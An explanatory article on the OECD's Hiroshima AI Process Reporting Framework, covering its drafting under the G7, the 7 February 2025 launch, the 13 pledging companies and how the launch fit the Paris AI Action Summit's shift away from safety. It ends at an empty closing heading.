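# The launch of the OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework around the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

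## What is the Reporting Framework, and how was it prepared?

The Reporting Framework is an online questionnaire in which organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence describe how they manage its risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the questionnaire and publishes the answers. It built the framework at the request of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part). The questions follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 issued in October 2023. When the questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, the OECD (2025) presented it as the first global framework for companies to report on their efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy.

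### The code behind the questions

The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on rules for advanced AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. At their Hiroshima summit that May, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up talks by the end of the year on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. By 1 December 2023 the ministers had a four-part package: an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who works with AI, the code of conduct for developers, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) is an account of this history by two officials of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which led Japan's part in the process.

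The code, whose full title is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists 11 actions. Actions 1 and 2 concern finding and fixing risks. Under them, developers should test a system before and after release, using both their own and outside testers, and keep watching for misuse and weaknesses once it is public. The listed risks include hacking, models that copy themselves, bias, disinformation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

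Under Actions 3 to 5, developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose their policies for managing risk. Actions 6, 7 and 11 cover the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), watermarks or other marks on AI-generated content, and safeguards for personal data and intellectual property. Actions 8 to 10 concern safety research, the use of AI on problems such as climate change and global health, and technical standards. Much of this is qualified by phrases like "where appropriate" and "where technically feasible", so developers have wide room to decide what an action requires of them.

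The scope is just as loose. By "advanced AI systems" the G7 meant the most advanced systems, including leading foundation models (large, general models that others adapt to particular uses) and generative AI. This definition is nearly circular and sets no threshold of computing power or capability. The OECD later took a much wider view of who could fill in the questionnaire, wide enough to cover a spam filter. It counts any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the framework's first year.

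The larger problem with the code was that outsiders had no way to see who followed it. The code was voluntary, and although developers were supposed to publish information about their systems and policies, each could do so in its own format and its own place, or not at all. The G7 governments anticipated this problem, and in the code they committed to proposing "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable", in consultation with the OECD and others. That commitment led to the Reporting Framework.

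### From Trento to the December agreement

Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, did most of the work. At a meeting in Verona and Trento that ended on 15 March, the ministers for industry, technology and digital affairs adopted the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually known as the Trento declaration. An annex says that monitoring the code should foster accountability among developers and help to understand the code's "impact and effectiveness". It also limits the monitoring to organisations that voluntarily commit to the code. This settled the most important design question, whether to monitor developers that had made no commitment, before anyone had drafted a questionnaire.

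The OECD took advice from a task force of 17 organisations, which it lists in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Fourteen were companies, counting Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind separately, as the OECD does. The American companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Mistral AI came from France, iGenius and Leonardo from Italy, and NEC and NTT from Japan. The other three members were a German AI research centre, France's national testing laboratory, and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The OECD describes the framework as a collaboration with "all stakeholder communities", but the task force was made up mostly of the kind of firms that would later fill in the form. This probably helped to produce questions that companies could answer. Members did not have to file a report, however, and fewer than half of the 17 did, according to Bogen and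 colleagues.

At their Apulia summit in June, the G7 heads of government welcomed the reporting framework, looked forward to a pilot, and added the idea of a "brand" to identify participating organisations (G7 Apulia communiqué, 2024). When the OECD announced the pilot in July, it argued that a common form could spare companies operating in several jurisdictions some duplicate reporting and make publicly available information easier to compare.

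The pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July, but this appears to be a mistake, since the OECD and the G7 ministers both give 19 July. Twenty organisations took part, from the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands. They included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and consultancies that audit AI. None came from Italy, which was chairing the G7, or from France, which was about to host the next AI summit, although both countries had organisations on the task force.

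The G7 kept the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be candid. The public knows of them through a summary written by the OECD Secretariat, the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Participants liked the draft's broad coverage and its close fit with the code. Their complaints were mostly about filling in the form. Fourteen of the 20 wanted repetitive questions merged, 13 wanted bullet points, hyperlinks and other formatting, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples.

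Nine respondents also asked what key terms meant, including "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Six wanted a better fit with other voluntary schemes such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which AI companies had made promises about severe risks at a summit in Seoul that May. Six asked what would happen to their answers, and four of these worried about the exposure of confidential or commercially sensitive information. Some were also interested in a choice of disclosure levels, so that an organisation could let the OECD publish only aggregate results. The summary does not record any participant asking for outside checks on the answers, which is unsurprising because the participants would have been the ones checked.

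The G7's digital ministers discussed these findings in Cernobbio on 15 October. In their joint statement, *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), they said they aimed to advance the framework by the end of the year. The G7 Italian Presidency set out plans to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, cut overlapping text, build an online interface and propose the brand.

The OECD met some of the respondents' requests. It built the interface, made the text boxes optional on yes/no questions, and supplied a blank Word version for organisations that needed to gather answers from several departments. It did not set a length limit or give respondents a choice about disclosure. Overlap with other schemes was only partly addressed. The OECD promotes the framework as consistent with several risk management systems, but states in a disclaimer on its site that a report should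 not be treated as compliance or equivalence with any other framework, so a company with several sets of commitments still has to satisfy each one.

According to Teramura and Iida, the G7 agreed in December 2024 on the final questionnaire and the procedure for running it. The OECD posted the pilot findings on 19 December. It had planned to open the operational version in the last quarter of 2024, but opened it in February 2025, a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

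### What went online

The first version had 39 questions in seven parts. The OECD replaced it with version 2.0 in 2026. The part titles below come from *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The summaries beside them draw on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

| Part | What organisations report on |
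|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How they classify risks, look for them and test for them |
| 2. Risk management and information security | Data quality, privacy, intellectual property, security practices specific to AI |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | The reports and technical documentation they produce |
| 4. Organizational governance, incident management and transparency | Internal governance, staff training, response to incidents |
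| 5. Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | How users learn that they are dealing with an AI system or with AI-generated content |
| 6. Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate social risks | Projects, partnerships and spending on safety, security and environmental risks |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | Digital literacy, human-centred AI, beneficial uses |

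The parts do not match the 11 actions one for one. Part 1, for example, draws on Actions 1, 4, 6 and 10, according to the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

Some questions are open and others take a yes or a no. The first, which is open, is how the organisation defines or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks". Nine pilot participants had wanted key terms like that one explained, but this question leaves the definition to the respondent. A full answer might sort risks by origin (misuse, malfunction, biased data), grade them by severity, and say how severe a risk must be for the company to hold back a release. Two sentences about the company's risk-based approach would also count as an answer.

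A yes/no item three questions later covers whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those that other organisations share, to help identify risks. An organisation could answer "yes" whether its team reads such reports every day or has read only one. Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the vagueness in the published reports to this kind of wording, because many questions establish that an organisation has a practice but not what it involves. For instance, companies tended to confirm that they had policies on privacy but gave little detail about how they keep personal information out of a model's outputs.

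### The terms of reporting

The OECD accepts reports from organisations in its member countries, in countries in the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative), and in countries that adhere to its 2019 recommendation on AI. An organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes each submission in full, under the organisation's name. It may ask for supporting information that it does not publish.

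The OECD Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, checks that a submitting organisation comes from an eligible country and has answered every question, and that links and other supporting materials open. It does not assess or verify the substance of the answers. An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire appears on the OECD's website under the framework's brand, with its name, logo and report. The listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or systems, or certify that it complies with the code. Inside Privacy described the same limits in its account of the launch, so companies knew them from the start.

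Under these terms, nobody at the OECD watches what developers do, although the G7 and the OECD both call this "monitoring". The framework can produce a public file of dated statements in which named organisations answer the same questions. A customer can use it to compare two suppliers' answers, and a researcher can compare a company's 2025 statement with its 2026 statement or with its known conduct. A company that makes a specific claim there takes some risk if the claim is false. The risk grows with the detail, which also gives companies a reason to stay vague.

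Readers of the file still cannot learn whether the safety tests described in a report took place, or whether they were any good. A missing report also reveals little, because an organisation may follow the code closely without ever filing one. The second purpose in the Trento declaration, to learn what effect the code has had, is even harder to achieve. It requires knowing what developers would have done without the code, and a company's description of its current practice is weak evidence of that.

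The terms do allow the OECD to penalise an organisation for its conduct, by removing it from the online list. It may do so if the organisation acted out of line with its own report or knowingly gave false information. As the Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, evidence of either would most likely have to come from outside, for example from a journalist or a former employee. The OECD may also remove an organisation for failing to report within the year, ignoring a request for a supplementary submission, or being outside the eligible countries.

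## What happened at the launch on 7 February 2025, and who took part?

In *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024), published on 23 December, the Italian G7 Presidency announced that the questionnaire was finished and promised an online interface in early 2025. Three days later, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said in *Finalization of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) that the interface would open in February at the earliest. The OECD opened the site on 7 February.

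### The Rome meeting of 4 February

Three days before the launch, officials and companies involved in the framework met in Rome. The Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), an Italian institute for international affairs, hosted the meeting on behalf of the Italian prime minister's office, whose Department for Digital Transformation gave its patronage. The meeting marked the change in chair of the G7's working group on digital policy and technology, from Italy in 2024 to Canada in 2025.

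The programme, IAI's *Reporting Framework for the G7 HAIP Code of Conduct* (2025), set aside 90 minutes. Daniela Grazia Battisti, who headed the Italian side of the working group, and Elissa Golberg, Canada's ambassador to Italy, were to give the welcome. Three officials would then speak about the work: Audrey Plonk, deputy director of the OECD's directorate for science, technology and innovation; Josie Brocca, a director general in the Canadian government; and Yoichi Iida of MIC, who co-wrote the history of the Hiroshima AI Process with Teramura.

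Technology companies from the OECD's task force had the next 40 minutes, the longest slot of the afternoon and more time than the three officials had together. IAI's programme did not name the companies. The timetable gives some idea of how closely the G7 governments worked with the firms they were about to question.

IAI reported that Canada, Italy and Japan reaffirmed at the meeting that they wanted continuity between their three G7 presidencies, and that monitoring of the code was a central theme. It reported no decisions. Continuity was a concern because the G7 has no permanent secretariat, and a project can fade when the country that backed it gives up the chair. Japan had started this project, Italy had turned it into a questionnaire, and Canada would hold the presidency when the first reports arrived.

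### The event in Paris

The OECD hosted the launch in collaboration with the French government at OECD headquarters in Paris, from 11:30 to 13:00 on Friday 7 February. The published plan listed a demonstration of the new online platform, followed by a moderated roundtable with people from governments, industry, academia and civil society, then an open discussion with those in the room. Others could watch a livestream. The site had a reporting form that day but no reports to read, because the first were not due until April.

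In a notice to journalists, the OECD announced that three officials would attend:

- Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation
- Clara Chappaz, France's minister delegate for AI and digital technologies
- Takuo Imagawa, vice minister for policy coordination at MIC

The notice is good evidence of who was expected, but it was written before the event and can't confirm who attended. The OECD later posted a recording, *Launch of the framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima Code*, on a page that lists no speakers. Its blog post about the launch, *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025), doesn't name any either. Imagawa sat on a summit panel about voluntary commitments in Paris on 10 February, according to interface's *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), so it is likely, but not certain, that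 he attended the launch on the 7th.

André Meyer-Vitali, of the Centre for European Research in Trusted Artificial Intelligence (CERTAIN), did leave an account. In CERTAIN's *OECD presents reporting tool for advanced AI applications in Paris* (2025), he called it a pleasure to have been involved in the framework's "development, testing and now the official launch". This is a friendly remark from someone who had helped to make the tool, and it doesn't show whether participants disagreed at the roundtable, or about what.

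It is unclear whether other G7 governments sent representatives. The OECD's press notice announced "G7 representatives including" Chappaz and Imagawa, so others may have attended, but it named nobody from the United States, Canada, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom or the European Union. This does not establish a boycott or a change in American policy, because a short press notice may mention only the most senior guests. The pledges from six American companies don't show whether the US government took part either, since companies could pledge regardless of their government's position.

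The launch overlapped with four other events on the OECD's list of more than a dozen it was involved in around the summit. A two-day conference on safe and ethical AI was under way in the same headquarters, and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, was among its speakers. At the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute were holding a panel on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer should act. Companies might describe such thresholds in their answers to the questionnaire, so some of the people best placed to judge those answers may have been at the panel instead of the launch.

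### Before the summit or during it?

The launch came three days before the AI Action Summit, which met at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February. The OECD has been inconsistent about the timing, and in a later appeal for reports, *Complete the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework by 15 April 2025* (2025), it placed the launch in February "during the AI Action Summit".

The phrase probably reflects how the French organisers dated the summit. In the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* (2025), Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy, gave the dates as 6 to 11 February, which include several days of surrounding events. The launch fell within those dates but was not part of the two-day leaders' meeting. The leaders there did not negotiate the framework, since the G7 had settled the questionnaire in December.

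A second discrepancy is a plain error on the front page of the reporting site, OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, which dates the launch to 7 February 2024, before the Trento declaration and the pilot. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) has the correct year.

### Two announcements, and two claims to the launch

The OECD and MIC each issued a press release that day, and the two releases gave different impressions of whose project this was.

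In its release, the OECD wrote that it had launched the framework itself. It mentioned Japan's presidency once, as the origin of the Hiroshima AI Process, and did not mention Italy, although the G7 had drafted and tested the questions under the Italian presidency. Most of the release is about companies. The OECD credited some of the largest developers with an instrumental role in the pilot and named all 13 that had pledged to report. Cormann said that the framework would let companies "demonstrate their focus on safety, accountability, and transparency". His wording implies that the companies already have this focus and need only a place to show it.

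Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presented the framework as the work of governments. It said the G7 began the process under Japan's presidency, developed the monitoring under Italy's, and agreed on the questionnaire "with the cooperation of the OECD". The ministry listed the seven Japanese participants but none of the American ones. It did not mention the Paris event, although one of its vice ministers was due to attend, or the April date for first reports.

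Other accounts are also divided over whether the OECD or the G7 launched the framework. The OECD credits itself in its blog post, but on the front page of its reporting site it credits the G7, with the OECD in support. The trade news service MLex published its notice at 12:32 Paris time, while the event was still in progress. The headline, *AI developers get first global framework to report safe, trustworthy technology* (2025), goes on to credit the G7, and the summary describes the portal as hosted by the OECD. Business at OECD, which represents employers and companies at the organisation, also credited the G7 in April.

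These accounts are broadly consistent. The G7 governments asked for the framework and approved its contents, and the OECD built the site, opened it and held the event. The OECD can fairly be called the launcher, as long as the G7 is credited with the decision. This distinction matters somewhat to a company deciding whether to file a report. The report would go to the OECD, which had no power to regulate the company, but seven governments and the European Union, some of which did have that power, had approved the questions.

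### The 13 pledging companies

The OECD called the 13 companies "leading AI developers". The table lists them alongside the membership of the OECD's task force and a later classification from slides that Iida presented in November 2025. The slides, *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* (roughly, "the state of governance debates in the digital field, including AI"; Iida, 2025), sort organisations that had filed reports into developers, deployers (which mainly use AI in their own products and services) and advisory bodies. The classification omits Amazon, which is not in the slides' list of filed reports.

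| Company | Country | On the task force? | Later classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Yes, through Amazon Web Services | None |
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Developer |
| Fujitsu | Japan | No | Developer |
| Google | United States | Yes | Developer |
| KDDI | Japan | No | Deployer |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes | Developer |
| NEC | Japan | Yes | Developer |
| NTT | Japan | Yes | Developer |
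| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Developer |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | No | Developer |
| Rakuten | Japan | No | Deployer |
| Salesforce | United States | No | Deployer |
| SoftBank | Japan | No | Developer |

Seven of the companies are Japanese and six are American. None is European or Canadian, although France co-hosted the launch, Italy had chaired the drafting and Canada had just taken over the presidency.

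Mistral AI from France, iGenius and Leonardo from Italy, OpenText from Canada, and Meta and Databricks from the United States had all been on the task force, but none of them had pledged to report by the day of the launch. Meta and Mistral AI were the best-known Western developers of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot withdraw weights after releasing them, so these two companies' accounts of how they test models before release would have been especially useful.

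None of the six gave a reason in the launch announcements. A company might have wanted to see the final form first, been busy with the summit, or thought that the European Union's AI Act already imposed enough requirements. Companies could also still file a report without having pledged. The list shows who was willing to be named on 7 February, and it would be unfair to treat a company's absence from it as a refusal.

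Japan's role in the process probably helps explain why most of the companies were Japanese. Japan had founded the process and named it after Hiroshima, and MIC encouraged participation. At the end of February, the ministry hosted a Tokyo meeting of about 40 members of the Friends Group, the countries and regions that support the process. According to Iida, one stated aim was to get AI developers in those countries to take part in the Reporting Framework. The ministry had presumably recruited companies in Japan too, though neither announcement explains how the pledges came about. The Japanese pledges also extended further beyond the task force that had worked on the framework, which included only two of the seven Japanese companies but five of the six American ones.

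The 13 also differed in their type of business. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were building some of the most capable models. KDDI is a telecommunications operator, Rakuten is best known for online shopping, and Salesforce sells business software. Iida's slides class these last three as deployers, which fits poorly with the OECD's phrase about leading developers. The gravest risks the code covers, such as help with biological weapons or models that copy themselves, arise mainly with the strongest models, so a handful of the 13 pledges mattered far more than the rest for those risks. The other pledges could still help customers who wanted to know how a supplier handles data or bias.

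### What the companies promised

The OECD said the companies had "pledged to complete the inaugural framework", meaning they would fill in the questionnaire in its first round. MIC said only that the seven Japanese companies had "expressed their intention to participate". Neither body published a text that the companies had signed.

Read literally, the pledge committed companies only to answering questions. It did not require them to test their models more thoroughly, delay a risky release, let outsiders check their answers or provide a minimum level of detail. The terms of reporting would tie a company to the code once it filed, but a company could meet the pledge by describing what it already did. The pledge also created no legal duty. The law firm Covington noted in Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) that neither the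 code nor the framework rests on binding law like the EU's AI Act.

The OECD "invited" first reports by 15 April and said that it would accept submissions on a rolling basis afterwards, so a company that missed the date could still report. In its press release, the OECD also told organisations that they were "welcome to update their reports annually", although the terms require them to report every year.

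Business groups took care to keep reporting voluntary. On 14 April, the day before the first reports were due, Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) called the framework a "promising potential tool" and described reporting as "at the discretion of individual organizations".

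## How did the launch fit a summit that put less weight on safety?

The AI Action Summit was the third in a series that began with the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. The first two centred on the severe risks of the most advanced models. France changed the focus, so the OECD opened a questionnaire about managing risk just as the main international meeting on AI risk was moving to other subjects.

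### From safety to action

In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, interpreted the change of name from "safety" to "action" as a turn from managing risk to promoting the use of AI. The Paris summit was also larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas the British had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries. Caroli thought the larger crowd helped France attract investment but made consensus much harder.

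The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives for the summit: to give many users access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", to make AI easier on the environment, and to make global governance of AI effective and inclusive. The programme had five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

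On paper, the summit still covered safety, but as part of trust, one of its five themes. The organisers called safety and security "central to trust" in the AI Action Summit press kit, and planned to take stock of the voluntary commitments that large developers had already made. In his foreword, President Emmanuel Macron put trusted AI, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits", first among the summit's priorities. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs wrote in a May 2025 memo, *L'intelligence artificielle*, that France had sought to widen the scope beyond risks.

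The summit's main text also put less weight on safety. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities. Five concern access, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. The sixth includes safety as one of seven qualities, calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories also wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control.

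JD Vance, the US vice president, was blunter, telling the leaders on 11 February that he had not come to discuss AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", he said (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator, a British magazine, used to introduce its transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

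Vance's main target was binding regulation. He warned that too much of it could kill the industry, criticised the European Union's laws on online content and personal data, and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Reporting Framework was a voluntary questionnaire that six American companies had just pledged to fill in, so the speech was not an attack on it. But the speech did make it unlikely that the new administration would spend much effort promoting the framework. The G7 had agreed on the questionnaire in December, when the Biden administration was still in office, and Donald Trump became president on 20 January.

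### Who refused to sign, and why

The AI Action Summit statement published by the Canadian prime minister's office lists the European Union, the African Union Commission and 58 countries, including China, as signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom were the only G7 countries that did not sign.

The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. Caroli wrote that the government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That fits Vance's speech, but it is not an official position.

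A British minister, Twycross (2025), wrote in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that the United Kingdom agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought it did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, however, that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with".

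Birtwistle had a point, because the government had complained only about omissions. National security is a narrower concern than safety, so the refusal was not a protest on behalf of safety as a whole. National security more clearly covers an enemy using AI for a cyberattack than a biased hiring system or a company losing control of its own model. Days after the summit, the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

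The United Kingdom and the United States, two of the governments behind the Reporting Framework, declined to sign the summit statement, which acknowledged the Hiroshima AI Process by name. The British explanation did not mention the process and the Americans gave no explanation, so their refusals are weak evidence of how either government viewed the framework.

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, again leaving safety out of the title. Trust remained part of the planned results, which included a "Trusted AI Commons" that the OECD intended to contribute to through the Global Partnership on AI. On this limited evidence, India continued the French approach of treating trust as one part of a broader agenda.

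### Was Paris a missed opportunity?

Caroli reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign a declaration that it considered vague and unambitious. The most capable models had improved enormously since Bletchley, and Caroli argued that the risks had grown with them, yet the leaders preferred to talk about speeding up.

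She also wrote that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This is too strong, because the statement had a passage on trust and safety and the programme included trust as a theme. Her claim is closer to the truth for severe risks, which the signatories left out of the statement.

Some people welcomed the summit's reduced emphasis on safety, which others regretted. Richards (2025), who works on technology policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits on safety.

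The organisers emphasised usefulness and inclusion. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, told a committee of French deputies on 5 February that the aim was to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also gave an economic goal of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). In March the minister Clara Chappaz told the same committee that France had invited countries from all over the world, not only those that develop the well-known models. She argued that a technology with such large effects should not be left to a few big companies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025).

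The best evidence for this position is that, by the press kit's count, only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none. People in those 119 countries are affected by whether a model is dangerous, but also by whether they can use it and what it does to their jobs.

The wider agenda also produced results that a safety summit probably would not have, including Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. It started with $400 million according to Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, or €400 million according to the French government. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose representative sat on the summit's steering committee, acknowledged that France "chose to move away from the safety focus" and credited the broader scope with drawing in thousands of people.

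These are good reasons for adding subjects to the agenda, but they do not explain why the leaders said so little about severe risks. The critics have the better argument on that point, because a statement that covered energy use and labour markets could also have included a paragraph on dangerous models.

Specialists kept working on safety in Paris while the leaders mostly spoke about other things, so the critics' case is weaker if it means that safety work stopped. The trust theme covered the international network of AI safety institutes, the international scientific report on AI safety and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The network held its second meeting at the summit. On 10 February, Amodei himself appeared in the main programme with Yoshua Bengio, the computer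 scientist who led the scientific report, in a session on safe and trustworthy AI that OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* describes as a highlight.

### A launch among the side events

About 100 side events surrounded the summit, and much of the discussion of risk took place there. Caroli wrote that, apart from industry and investors, the participants "seemed to be having an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". The launch of the Reporting Framework belonged to this second summit, and the OECD had a hand in several of its other events:

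- The conference at OECD headquarters on 6 and 7 February was the first held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence (IASEAI). The speakers included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Maria Ressa.
- On the morning of the launch, the session on risk thresholds across town took up how developers set such limits in practice, and whether limits of this kind can guide regulation at all.
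- On 9 February, an invitation-only meeting called AI Safety Connect presented a map of technical tools for AI safety.
- On 11 February, the day the leaders met, another closed event at OECD headquarters dealt with standards and risk management for advanced AI. SaferAI, a member of the framework's task force, helped to run it.

Unlike most of these, the launch had a procedure that governments had already approved and companies had promised to use. Even so, the summit's results barely reflected it. The signatories of the statement acknowledged "the G7 including the Hiroshima AI Process" in a long list of existing initiatives, next to the work of the United Nations, UNESCO and the African Union, but did not mention the Reporting Framework. They promised to "continue the work on AI transparency", which could include the framework, but the phrase is too general to tell.

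The French foreign ministry counted about 60 results from the summit, which it called "les actions de Paris pour l'IA" (the Paris actions for AI). Its memo covers only a selection of them. Those on international governance are an informal ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI and a survey of the needs and bodies involved in governing AI. The memo does not mention the Reporting Framework. The full list may include it, but the omission suggests that the French government, which had co-hosted the launch, did not count the framework among the summit's main achievements.

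Safety may not have been the only reason. In the press kit, the organisers cited the G7 Hiroshima AI Process as an example of the parallel initiatives that had created "a complex landscape that is often insufficiently inclusive". This was awkward because France was helping to launch the project's next stage that same week. Whatever its questions covered, a scheme designed by seven rich countries and the European Union was poorly suited to a summit that aimed to include the rest of the world.

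Some of the framework's likely supporters also overlooked it. On the day of the launch, TECH7 (2025), a group of technology trade associations from the G7 countries, published recommendations for the summit. It called the Hiroshima AI Process a "cornerstone" for cooperation and asked for "tangible and evidenced outcomes" from its principles, but did not mention the new public reporting system.

On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) also published a post about the summit. OpenAI was one of the 13 pledging companies, but it wrote only about its commitments from the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The post listed the safety documents OpenAI had issued for five models since Seoul, including o1, and the tests that the American and British safety institutes had run on o1 and its preview version.

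### Two sets of voluntary promises

Those promises were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies that signed them in Seoul were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, so two voluntary schemes reached the public at almost the same time.

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Reporting Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Seoul summit, May 2024 | G7 code of October 2023 |
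| Subject | Severe risks from the most advanced models | A wide range, from severe risks to privacy, copyright and digital literacy |
| What a company promises | To define severe risks and when it would hold back a model | To answer set questions about its practices |
| Form | Each company writes its own document | Every company fills in the same form |
| First deadline | The Paris summit | 15 April 2025 |

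The Seoul commitments are more demanding in substance than the OECD's questionnaire. A company has to decide in advance what would be too dangerous to release, and anyone who has read its answer can later hold the company to it. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, tracked risks in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and rated each from low to critical. A company could complete the questionnaire without committing to any such limit.

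The advantage of the questionnaire is that companies cannot choose their own topics. The Seoul format let them do so, and their responses varied as a result. Sara Hooker, vice president of research at Cohere, a developer of AI for businesses, said that her company's response centred on privacy, security, data and the effects of AI in different languages, while others were more concerned with "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". Readers would have had little basis for comparing Cohere's response with one of those.

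Hooker was speaking on a panel about voluntary commitments at the summit on the morning of 10 February. Audrey Plonk of the OECD moderated it, and the other speakers were Takuo Imagawa of MIC, the computer scientist John McDermid of the University of York, Peter Sarlin of the AI company AMD Silo AI, and Lisa Soder of the think tank interface. According to interface, the panel would examine how the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima AI Process were related, and how to turn these early steps into "genuine accountability". The fullest account of what the speakers said is an MLex report, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025).

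Soder had read the safety frameworks that companies were publishing under the Seoul commitments and found them full of phrases like "we may decide", which she did not think was enough for citizens or governments. She wanted organisations to go deeper than high-level questions, and she called it an important step to consider how to put the commitments "on the legislative footing". Her criticism of the Seoul frameworks applies at least as well to the OECD's questionnaire, where a short, general answer counts as complete.

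Sarlin accepted that voluntary commitments might bridge the gap between practice and legislation, but complained that they were adding "yet another complexity that practitioners eventually need to spend time with". Participants in the OECD's pilot had raised the same concern when they asked for a better fit with other schemes. Soder's proposal would help only if a law replaced some of the voluntary schemes. A law added on top of them would give developers one more set of questions to answer.

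Hooker doubted how useful voluntary commitments would be in the long run and wished luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile the responses. The OECD's approach interested her because it was "standardizing some of the questions to ask". Hersey went further, writing that the reports would be "directly comparable". That was optimistic, because each company decides for itself what counts as an unreasonable risk, and two answers to the same question may be about different things.

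### Did the summit sideline the launch, or shape it?

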